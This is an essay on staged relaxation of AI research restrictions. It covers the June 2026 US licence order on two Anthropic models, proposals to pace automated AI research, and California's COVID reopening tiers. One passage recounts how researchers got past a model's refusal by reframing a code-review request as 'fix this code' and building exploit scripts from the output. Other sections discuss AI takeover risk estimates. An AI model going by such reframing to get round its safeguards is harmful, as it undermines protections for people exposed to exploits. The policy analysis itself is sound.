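# Staged relaxation of AI research restrictions, with probation periods and snap-back clauses

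## What staged relaxation is, and how US curbs on two AI models were lifted in June 2026

In staged relaxation, a government or company lifts part of a restriction, watches what follows, and makes a fresh decision before lifting more. Most versions include a rule for putting the restriction back if things go wrong. Health authorities reopened shops and schools this way during the COVID-19 pandemic, and professional regulators sometimes restore suspended licences on similar terms. Governments and AI companies are now weighing limits on some kinds of AI research, and any that adopt such limits will have to decide how to end them.

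The closest precedent in AI came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department cut off access to two of the world's most capable AI models, then restored it in two steps within eighteen days. The episode had most of the elements of a staged relaxation in rough form, though nobody designed it as one. It targeted use of the models and affected research only marginally.

### Three letters

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work under its Project Glasswing programme.

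Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and News Times carried its account in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). "Until further notice", Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason. The requirement also covered "deemed exports", the US legal term for releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, such as a Canadian visiting Chicago. It therefore applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

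Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick apparently wanted that result. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the newsletter writer Zvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a phone call that evening. Lutnick answered "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the company could not then have the model out.

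The reason for the order came out gradually. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that officials believed they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. The source was a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who describes herself as apparently the only outside expert to have read the report, gave an unflattering account of it, which Zvi reprints. According to her, Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems, so the researchers asked it to "fix this code" and then manually turned the results, in several steps, into scripts for testing the patches. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the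 same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit.

Officials gave a different account. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce branch that runs export controls, testified in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Administration sources also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when they raised the jailbreak, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The public evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow technical question, but most of it comes from Anthropic, and the government has published no analysis to counter it.

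Within two days of the order, more than 120 security and technology professionals had signed an open letter asking for the order to be withdrawn, PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for a reply by 26 June. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published the questions. Several concerned how the requirement would be lifted, including what criteria the Department would use, on what timeline, and who in the administration would decide.

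On that day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which let it supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the entities listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and "appropriate safeguards", without describing either. He kept the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to alter the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

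The third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the three commitments that Lutnick gave as grounds: Anthropic would proactively detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reconsider and reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments" (letter quoted in Alberto, *Fable is Back*). Fable 5 returned to customers on 1 July.

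| Date of letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Anthropic's foreign staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign person; offline for all customers | Same | Licence needed for both models |
| 26 June | No licence for 100+ listed US institutions | Still offline | Mythos 5 without a licence |
| 30 June | No licence | No licence | Both models without a licence |

### The parts of the design

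Each row of the table is a *rung*, meaning one level of restriction in a series ordered from strictest to lightest. Staged relaxation means lifting restrictions one rung at a time, with a decision at each rung. Commerce restored access to the model with fewer safeguards before the one with more, perhaps because it ranked releases by audience and saw less risk in a hundred or so known institutions than in the whole public, whatever the model. An exemption for British users and companies would have been another possible rung. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, reportedly asked for one, but an official told the New York Post that exempting even a close ally would be "completely illogical".

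An *indicator* is a quantity or event that somebody measures to judge whether a rung is safe. The closest thing to one in this case was Anthropic's reported success rate for a new classifier, a small AI system that screens exchanges with the main model and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic trained the classifier with the government's help and said it stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also raised more false alarms on ordinary coding requests. Commerce's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the old and new safeguards and agreed, by Anthropic's account, that both were extraordinarily strong. But a success rate against one known technique gives little idea of how many unknown ones remain, and Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely jailbreak-proof.

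A *release criterion* is a test result that must hold for a stated time before restrictions can move to a lighter level. For example, Commerce could have written that Fable 5 would return once government testers had seen the Amazon technique fail in 99 of 100 attempts for two weeks. Lutnick's letters record only that he had reached a favourable conclusion. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the 30 June letter rests on an updated evaluation of "diversion risk", the chance that a controlled item reaches someone who should not have it. As quoted in the press, neither letter gives the level of risk Commerce found or the level it would accept. The same gap existed on 12 June. Lutnick had not stated what was wrong, so nobody outside the talks could tell what would count as fixing it.

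A *probation period* is a fixed time after a relaxation during which someone monitors the indicators and restrictions can easily be reimposed. Four days separated the second letter from the third, and Anthropic spent at least part of them reconnecting the approved institutions, so Commerce probably could not have learned much in that time. A longer wait would not have helped much either, because officials can learn little about whether strangers can trick Fable 5 by watching vetted defenders use Mythos 5. Semafor reported on 26 June that the talks were already moving toward Fable 5's release, which suggests that the final step did not depend on the results of the partial one. Lutnick put no time limit on his right to reconsider, so after 30 June there was either no probation period or one with no end.

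A *trigger* is the reading, event or notice that starts reimposition. The 30 June letter has two, a broken commitment and changed circumstances. A broken commitment is at least a specific event, although it would be hard to show that anyone had broken a promise "to work diligently" with the government. Alberto points out that nearly any development would qualify as changed circumstances in a field where new capabilities are expected to keep appearing.

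*Snap-back* is the reimposition of a lifted restriction under a rule agreed beforehand. It can be *automatic*, taking effect unless someone acts to stop it, as with the United Nations sanctions on Iran, or *discretionary*, taking effect only if an official decides to reimpose the restriction. Lutnick's version is discretionary and barely amounts to a rule. The clause may not have added to his powers, since Commerce could presumably have sent another order like the one of 12 June without it. That order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence, and Kessler told Congress that such letters do not necessarily go through the review by other departments that licence applications receive. The clause did put Anthropic on notice, and it tied the threat of reimposition to the three commitments.

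The June relaxation proceeded in stages, under the threat of renewed curbs, but it lacked published indicators, a fixed probation period and an automatic trigger. This approach has some advantages. The parties settled in under three weeks, and a Commerce spokesman told Semafor that the speed was a merit. Officials may also have good reason not to publish a threshold that attackers could study. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise for the wider review of frontier models (models at or near the highest capability yet reached), in which the tests stay classified but developers can use a public measure of computing power or capability to determine whether they fall under review.

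Anthropic's proposal is more relevant to triggers. Its post on Fable 5's return said that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and offered a draft scoring scheme. The scheme rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. A regulator could set a threshold on such a score. As of 30 June the companies were still drafting the scheme, and Anthropic would have been scoring jailbreaks of its own models unless CAISI or someone else did it.

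### After the release

Commerce does not appear to have used the right it reserved. News reports up to early December 2026 give no sign of a new licence requirement on Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Is-informed letters are private, so the lack of news is weaker evidence than it would be for a published rule. But a second shutdown of a model on general sale would be very unlikely to go unnoticed, since the June one became public the same day. BIS (2026) issued a rule on "remote access" on 15 November, but it covers advanced chips and servers in data centres abroad, not models.

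The threat has also affected OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 to organisations that the White House had approved, about 20 according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. OpenAI did so at the government's request, without an order. Officials cleared a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the Anthropic order is an implicit threat to every later frontier model. Kessler came close to agreeing when he told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". In early August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for reviewing new frontier models but declined to publish it, so developers still cannot look up the conditions for release.

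Anthropic did not fully return to its position before the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judged that it effectively had, which is nearly right for access to Fable 5. But the classifier was stricter, Anthropic had made promises about models it had not yet built, and it was still coordinating with officials over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

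### Restricting a model and restricting research

The choice of export controls drew the heaviest legal criticism. The provision that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a short list of countries, while his order covered foreigners of every nationality. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, adds a more basic objection. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 never receives the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the working model, and so arguably receives no export. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar argument. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export law developed to control things, while what crossed the border here was the use of a capability.

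The order restricted access to two finished models, but Anthropic remained free to train their successors, run experiments, and use every other model it owned. The order affected research only because it also covered the company's foreign employees. This mattered because Anthropic's engineers had largely stopped writing code by hand. One of them, Nat McAleese, reported having "barely written a line of code since fable" in a post collected in Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. The government's legal case was also strongest for these employees, since the Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving an employee the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. Yet Lutnick exempted them in his second letter, four days before he restored public access, so Commerce was probably not worried about what Anthropic's researchers might build.

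The research restrictions under most discussion would target *automated AI research*, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. The worry is that this could lead to *recursive self-improvement*, in which each generation of AI speeds up the making of the next. New capabilities could then arrive faster than anyone can test them, with fewer people following the work closely enough to notice a fault before it passes into the next model. A company that suspects its own safeguards are behind may also want time to catch up. But the same research also produces better safeguards and useful products, and a company that stops may lose the lead to one that continues. Proposals include limits on how much *compute* (computing power for training, running and experimenting on models) a company may use for research, and on which models may do the work.

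Research restrictions are harder to police than the June order. Anyone with an account could see that Fable 5 was offline, but the public cannot see which model a company is using to work on its next training run. Research restrictions are also harder to restore. If Commerce had reimposed its licence requirement in August, customers would have lost Fable 5 again, more or less restoring the situation in June. But a laboratory that regains the use of AI researchers for two months and then loses it keeps whatever they discovered. Progress made between a relaxation and its reversal, and kept after the reversal, is called *retained progress*.

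That is one reason to treat lifting a restriction as a separate decision rather than a reversal of the original one. The evidence needed is also different. Commerce could impose its order on the basis of one worrying report. To lift it, officials had to judge that no comparable problem remained, and the shutdown had cut off the best source of information on that, which is widespread use of the model. The effect of doing nothing changes too. Inaction left the models available before 12 June, but the requirement then ran "until further notice", so they stayed off until daily talks changed that.

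People can also judge the two decisions differently. Zvi thought that the White House must be able to have a model taken offline, and that Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable 5 when officials first asked, even though their grounds were weak. Once the contents of the Amazon report were known, he saw no case for keeping the model offline another day.

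## Which restrictions on AI research can be eased by degrees

In June, Commerce could change only who had access to two finished models, so it restored access in two large steps. Several proposed limits on research would allow smaller steps, because each includes a number that a regulator can raise or lower, such as a share of computing power or a model's age in months.

The fullest list of options is in *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter about slowing automated AI research. The group spent less than a week on the proposals and calls them tentative. It designed them for slowing down and says much less about speeding up again, but a regulator could loosen any of them by changing the number. The last column of the table gives examples of such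 changes, which are not the group's.

| Restriction | What it limits | Who checks | One step of easing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | All training and research: 100% of compute serves outside customers | Auditors inside the company | Let 5% of compute go to research |
| External-inference floor (e.g. 70%) | Compute left over for research | Auditors with wide internal access, helped by whistleblowers | 70% to 65% |
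| Transparent safety-research floor (e.g. 25%) | Compute left over for unpublished research | Auditors, who check that the company publishes the work | 25% to 20% |
| Model-age rule (e.g. nine months) | Which models may do AI research | Auditors who review what the models are doing | Nine months to eight |
| Cap on assessed risk (e.g. 1% a month) | The estimated chance that a company causes an irreversible catastrophe | Several outside risk assessors | 1% to 1.2% |

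### Floors and caps on compute

An *external-inference floor* is the minimum share of a company's compute that must go to *external inference* (running finished models for outside customers). The company keeps earning money from its chips while it does less research. A full pause is a floor of 100%. Even then, some progress would continue, since engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models.

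The AI Futures Project would raise the safety floor, the minimum share of compute that companies must spend on safety research, in stages. Most research is partly about safety and partly about capabilities, and an outsider cannot easily tell the two apart, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used this compute to build a stronger model would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. The group would start the floor at about 5%, adjust the publication rules until they seemed to work, and then raise the floor to 25%.

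*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later proposal from the same group, replaces the two floors with a single cap on capabilities research and describes how a company would prove compliance. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company under no limit uses about 66% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for customers. Under the cap, capabilities research falls to 20% and the customers' share rises to 51%.

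By one estimate, a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress driven by AI itself, by about a year. Those who made the estimate doubt that a year would be enough and want governments to use the time to build something more durable.

The effect of each step depends on where the limit already stands. Floors of 70% and 25% leave 5% of compute for capabilities research, so lowering the inference floor by five points doubles it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With labour constant, doubling the compute makes progress about 37% faster. At a company that already spends 60% of its compute on research, five more points would add only about 4%. AI systems now do much of the labour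 and need compute to do it, so the real effects are probably larger in both cases. The AI Futures Project also assumes that published safety work helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which would cut the 37% figure to about 20%. Either way, the first steps out of a tight limit have the largest effect, so a regulator who wanted steps of equal effect would have to raise the research share by a constant proportion, not a constant number of points.

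A limit written as a percentage also loosens as a company grows, since a company under a 5% limit that doubles its data centres can double its research compute without any official decision. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests tying the limit to a fixed quantity instead, for example 10% of the industry's compute spending at the end of 2026. Any later increase in the limit would then need a decision.

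Measurement error limits how small a step can be. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that extra auditing measures could hold the error in a company's figures to about 6%, even if the company were trying hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the error is larger than the whole research allowance in the August proposal, and an auditor could not reliably tell a company at 5% from one at 10%, so steps of a point or two would be meaningless.

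### The model-age rule

Under a *model-age rule*, a company may use a model for AI research only if the model finished training at least a set time ago. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months. It expects the rule to slow progress less than the compute floors do while models are weak, and more once they are strong. It also expects outsiders to see each model before the company uses it to develop the next one. If AI does little to speed up AI research, the rule would hardly slow a company down, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement is close have less reason to oppose it.

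Auditors would have to judge whether a model's work counts as AI research, which the group thinks is feasible "with some iteration". The group would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if companies abused them.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the rule, a lag and a freeze. Under a lag, the permitted models are always, say, nine months old, so they improve every month without anyone having to approve the change. Under a freeze, the regulator picks a capability level, and companies may not use any model above it for research until the regulator moves the level. Westover's suggestion of barring all models made after January 2026 is a freeze defined by date instead of capability. Staged relaxation suits a freeze better, since somebody has to approve each move.

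Shortening the lag before a company can use a new model in its research has uneven effects. Suppose a company's newest strong model finished training seven months ago. Cutting the lag from nine months to eight changes nothing for that model, but cutting it from eight to seven makes the model available for the company's research all at once. The regulator can shorten the lag gradually, but the effect depends on when companies finish models. A regulator who knew those dates could at least anticipate the large jumps.

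elifland and romeo think compute caps are, on balance, about as good as lags and freezes or slightly better. They would combine the approaches if politics allowed, since a cap slows a company immediately while a lag has more effect later.

### A cap on risk

In its August post, the AI Futures Project called a cap on risk its best guess at the ideal system. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover in a coming period, and the government would cap the weighted average of their estimates. In the group's worked example, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of takeover, and regulation lowers that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies, this comes to roughly 1% a month each.

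The arithmetic holds only for a short period. If the monthly risks are independent, three companies at 1% a month reach a total risk of about 42% after eighteen months, the length of the critical phase at full speed in the example. After three years the total is about 66%. A cap that slowed companies down would therefore have to get stricter over time to hold the total constant.

It suits staged relaxation well because a company could earn more speed by becoming safer, even if the official number stayed the same. Under a compute cap, a careful company and a reckless one both get 15%.

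Westover, on the same blog three months later, argues against relying on such assessments for now because nobody knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable of serious damage is safe. Assessors would be making contestable judgements under heavy pressure to approve. Companies could get a certificate and carry on as before, regulators could favour some companies over others, and a system that restricts research only when danger is close may act too late. The August post had raised several of these problems, including the preparation that a risk cap would need, so the group has changed its preferred timing more than its ideal policy. The existing outside assessments that the post cites include at least one with no numerical estimate of risk. Until assessors can tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk, moving a cap by tenths of a percentage point won't make it more precise in practice.

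Dario Amodei supports a conditional rule of the kind Westover distrusts. He wants the law to block training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

### Anthropic's two weeks and six weeks

Anthropic has adopted a very mild model-age rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He calls this an experiment. He proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

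Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei wanted better alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend) and security than the company had at the time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

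That condition is the closest that any of these proposals comes to a release criterion, because it makes the end of a restriction depend on safety. It is still loose, since Anthropic has announced no measure of satisfactory progress and will do the judging itself. Amodei gives even less of a criterion for the waiting periods. He says that the 14 days may grow and that an agency could extend the legal wait, but he gives no test for either extension, and where he describes the waits he mentions nothing that would shorten or end them. He also writes that Anthropic would stop entirely if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but he does not say what would persuade it.

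Some critics thought the steps were far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) supposed that Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from losing the ability to stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would delay that loss by 84 days, and only if nobody made any progress during them. He thought a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

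Forecasters' estimates are even lower. Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's modelling of each measure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model separately for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
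|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later (60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months later (60–90 days) | 126 days later |

Lifland's median estimate is that a six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though Lifland thinks that figure slightly too low. Neither a waiting period nor a training delay slows progress much, because research continues. During a waiting period, researchers keep using the previous model, which is only a little worse. During a training delay, they keep finding better methods, and the company can apply them all when the run starts.

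These estimates come from a single model with wide uncertainty, built by people who favour a much longer slowdown, so the agreement between the two sets does not independently confirm them. But the mechanism behind them is hard to dispute. Even the 60-day wait is much shorter than the "extra year or two" that *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei bases his case for modest steps on competition. In a passage reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he argues that six weeks is "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He believes that stopping altogether is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build AI first. He says even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately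 starting work on its successor. During the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

His figure and Lifland's are compatible, because six weeks may set Anthropic back considerably in next spring's product race and still barely move the date at which AI takes over AI research. The value of the fixes depends on how many serious holes were among the 18,000, which Anthropic has not made clear. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just reached a natural gap between training runs. Outsiders cannot rule that out, but Anthropic now has embedded evaluators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, who could check.

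Parrack (2026) also disputes the competitive argument in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that the American advantage over China is mainly a nine-to-one lead in compute, not a few months of research, and that the country therefore has room to go slower. If that is right, the small steps reflect rivalry among American companies, which a law binding all of them could remove. Amodei's proposal is consistent with this, since the legal wait he proposes for everyone is four to six times as long as the one he imposes on Anthropic alone.

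### How the larger plans would end

More ambitious plans tend to give less detail about how they would end. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI, a British research organisation, proposed coordinated pausing, in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause the relevant work, and other developers would be told and do the same. All of them would resume only once they met certain safety thresholds, which the proposal leaves for others to set.

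The draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to prevent the building of superintelligence, gives the decision to an international body. Westover, who supports such a ban, would keep it until there is a science of how to build powerful AI safely. Delegates from rival governments would find it hard to agree that such a science existed.

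*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's own plan for an international slowdown, drew the objection that it described a good outcome without saying who would decide to speed up or slow down, or by what rule. Westover's November post gives a partial answer. Ideally, it says, a competent team would decide at every moment how much AI research to allow, but nobody could agree on such an arrangement or write it into law. Governments would instead make broad judgements, using risk assessments as one input. The August post adds that an international agreement could last for years or decades, which leaves time to work out difficult rules after signing. These are fair points about what a treaty can specify on its first day, but they do not settle who breaks a deadlock. If the restriction stays in force by default, a government that objects to easing can block it by refusing to agree.

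In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), AI researcher Katja Grace argues that people worry too much that AI development, once stopped, would not restart for an extremely long time. She thinks this risk is low because people would hardly forget about something so valuable. She is probably right that a stop would end, but her argument is less reassuring about when and how. If a stop ended because people ran out of patience, even the strictest restrictions could be lifted all at once.

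Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes a related complaint that pauses halt progress only to resume it from a worse position. He prefers an adjustable speed, faster when security is comfortable and slower when institutions cannot cope, but concedes that no one yet knows how to implement this.

Some shorter plans include conditions for easing restrictions, which usually depend on rivals. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause by one company that ends if no one else joins, with staff moved to alignment and products in the meantime. The company would still have to decide whether others had really joined, and Irving warns that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence. The AI Futures Project would let the United States speed up if Chinese dominance became imminent, and would relax its risk cap if China accelerated. Lifland would resume development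 only if talks with China failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing. In each case the restriction eases because of what rivals do, even if nothing has become safer. A relaxation rule should treat easing because of rivals separately from easing because of improved safety, since safety indicators will not help a regulator who is responding to rivals.

### An order for easing

The AI Futures Project would introduce its restrictions from the simplest to the most demanding, starting with a pause, then either the compute floors or the model-age rule, and eventually a cap on risk. This sequence is already a staged relaxation, since each later stage allows more research than a pause does.

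The first step of easing is the hardest to administer. During a full pause, any capabilities research an auditor finds is a breach. Once the limit is 5%, the auditor has to decide what counts as research and measure it, so the logging and disclosure system must work before the pause ends. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every restriction short of switching off the chips needs such a system, including waiting periods, because a company could otherwise run forbidden work on unmonitored chips. A regulator could require the disclosures during the pause, when mistakes in them matter least.

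After that, compute is the best thing to ease in small amounts. Auditors can check it every two weeks, and a regulator can raise the research share by a fifth or a quarter at a time, provided each step is larger than the measurement error. The model-age rule should probably stay at its full length during this period. It has most of its effect when models are strong, and the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable then, because the risks are greater and the AI systems available to help with safety research are better. The group's main objection to a constant compute percentage is that most of the delay it produces comes too early. On this view, a regulator might loosen the compute limit while models are weak and tighten it again as they approach the ability to automate research.

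The next step is to shorten the lag in the model-age rule, one model at a time rather than one month at a time, because a model is either working on its successor or not. Before agreeing to a shorter lag, the regulator could name and examine each model it would admit. The safety floor can also be lowered gradually, but there is little reason to hurry, because it supports work that the later steps depend on. A cap on risk would replace these limits only if assessors had become good enough at judging risk to justify it.

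Some decisions can't be made in stages, so they need a full review beforehand. A company either starts a large training run or waits, and once the run is finished, the new model exists. Ending a complete ban on AI doing research is also all-or-nothing, even if the first model allowed is an old one. Anthropic will make such a decision in January, when it judges whether its security and alignment have improved enough to begin pretraining.

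## Conditions for moving between steps: the COVID-19 reopening tiers

California ran its reopening scheme, the Blueprint for a Safer Economy, in all 58 of its counties from the end of August 2020 to 15 June 2021. A county could reopen its restaurants' dining rooms once it had no more than seven new COVID-19 cases a day per 100,000 residents and a low enough share of positive tests, and anyone could look up both numbers. By contrast, Anthropic will end its training delay when it is satisfied with its own progress. Few examples of staged relaxation have had written conditions as full as the Blueprint's for moving in both directions. Even so, the state suspended the scheme's timetable after eleven weeks because cases were growing too fast for it.

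The Blueprint replaced a looser system in which counties vouched for their own readiness to reopen. Cases surged after that summer's reopening, and Governor Gavin Newsom said that reopening decisions would now depend entirely on data about the virus's spread, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Here's how California's new coronavirus reopening rules will affect you*.

### Four tiers and the rules for moving between them

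California placed each county in one of four tiers based on its rate of new cases and the share of tests that were positive. The thresholds below are the original ones, which the State of California's *Blueprint for a Safer Economy* (2021) still listed in January 2021.

| Tier | New cases a day per 100,000 people | Positive tests | What could open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple (widespread) | More than 7 | More than 8% | Restaurants outdoors only |
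| Red (substantial) | 4–7 | 5–8% | Restaurants indoors at 25% of capacity |
| Orange (moderate) | 1–3.9 | 2–4.9% | Some indoor businesses, with modifications |
| Yellow (minimal) | Less than 1 | Less than 2% | Most indoor businesses, with modifications |

To move to a lighter tier, a county had to stay in its current tier for at least 21 days and meet the next tier's criteria for two consecutive weeks. It could move only one tier at a time, even if its numbers qualified it for more. The 21 days covered the virus's incubation period and gave officials time to measure the effect of the last step, according to the law firm Manatt's *Governor Newsom Announces New Blueprint for Economic Recovery*. If the two indicators pointed to different tiers, the stricter one applied (LexBlog, 2020).

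A county moved back if either indicator stayed in a stricter tier's range for two consecutive weeks, and it then had three days to make the closures that tier required. As written, the rule was close to an automatic snap-back, since no official had to decide that conditions had worsened.

In October the state added a condition for easing restrictions in larger counties. Positive tests in the most disadvantaged quarter of neighbourhoods also had to fall below a set level. The California Department of Public Health's *Blueprint For a Safer Economy: Equity Focus* states that this figure would not be used to move a county back to a stricter tier. The rule was meant to promote fairness, but it also made a less restrictive tier harder to enter than to stay in, which reduces the chance that a county near a threshold will open and close every few weeks.

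The same document let a county move up before its case rate qualified if its positivity was very low, both overall and in those neighbourhoods, and its cases were not rising by more than 5%. In return, a smaller increase in its case rate could send it back: more than 15% for two weeks. A regulator of AI research could offer a company the same bargain, easing restrictions earlier but reimposing them at a lower threshold.

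### Los Angeles, Fresno and the 24-day delay

Los Angeles County started in purple. Mt. SAC's *Blueprint for a Safer Economy* (2020), a guide from a community college in the county, calculated that the county had to get down to about 707 new cases a day to qualify for red. The county had averaged 1,464 a day in the week to 25 August and 1,288 in the week after, when 9.3% of tests were positive. If cases had kept falling by 12% a week, the county would have fallen below 707 in the fifth week, needed a sixth week to confirm it, and moved to red around 20 October. But it was still in purple when the winter surge came.

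Fresno County, in the Central Valley, had been in the red tier for weeks by mid-November, according to KVPR's *Newsom Pulls 'Emergency Brake,' Rolls Back Most Of California* (2020). The ordinary rules for moving such a county back to a stricter tier were slow. The state needed two weeks of bad data, waited another seven days for late test results, then gave businesses three days to comply, for a total of 24 days from the first bad day to the closures. The real figure was a little higher, because officials assessed the numbers on Mondays, announced tiers on Tuesdays and started the three days on Wednesdays.

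On 16 November Newsom said that daily cases had doubled in ten days, according to KQED's *California Tightens Coronavirus Restrictions, Most Counties Must Close Nonessential Indoor Businesses*. California Insider reported that he also said cases had risen by 51.3% in one week at the start of November and by 39.2% in the worst week of June. Over 24 days, these rates would multiply cases by more than five, about four and about three respectively. A county that crossed the purple line at seven cases per 100,000 would have reached between 22 and 37 by the time it closed its dining rooms 24 days later. These figures assume steady growth, and people often become more careful before anyone orders them to, but the rule was clearly slow compared with the spread of the virus.

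Some of the delay made tier decisions more accurate. The seven-day lag gave officials time to assign cases to the right county, and a second reading helped protect a county from closing because of one odd week. The next section covers the statistics of how much protection a second reading gives. The three days did not improve accuracy but were a courtesy to businesses.

### The emergency brake

On 16 November the state abandoned the timetable and moved 39 counties back in one announcement, 28 of them to purple, the strictest tier. This put 94.1% of Californians in purple from the next day, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom Announces New Immediate Actions to Curb COVID-19 Transmission* (2020). EdSource's *Covid surge pushes number of 'purple' counties from 13 to 41* reported that the increase took a week.

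The state also rewrote the rules for moving back. CASBO, an association of school business officials, listed the changes: one week of data would be enough, a county could drop more than one tier at once, officials could act on any day of the week, and businesses had to comply the day after an announcement. Officials also used more recent data. An archived page from the State of California (2020) shows that the tiers in force on 24 November used results up to 18 November. These changes cut the delay to about two weeks, but cases doubling every ten days would still grow by a factor of 2.6 in that time.

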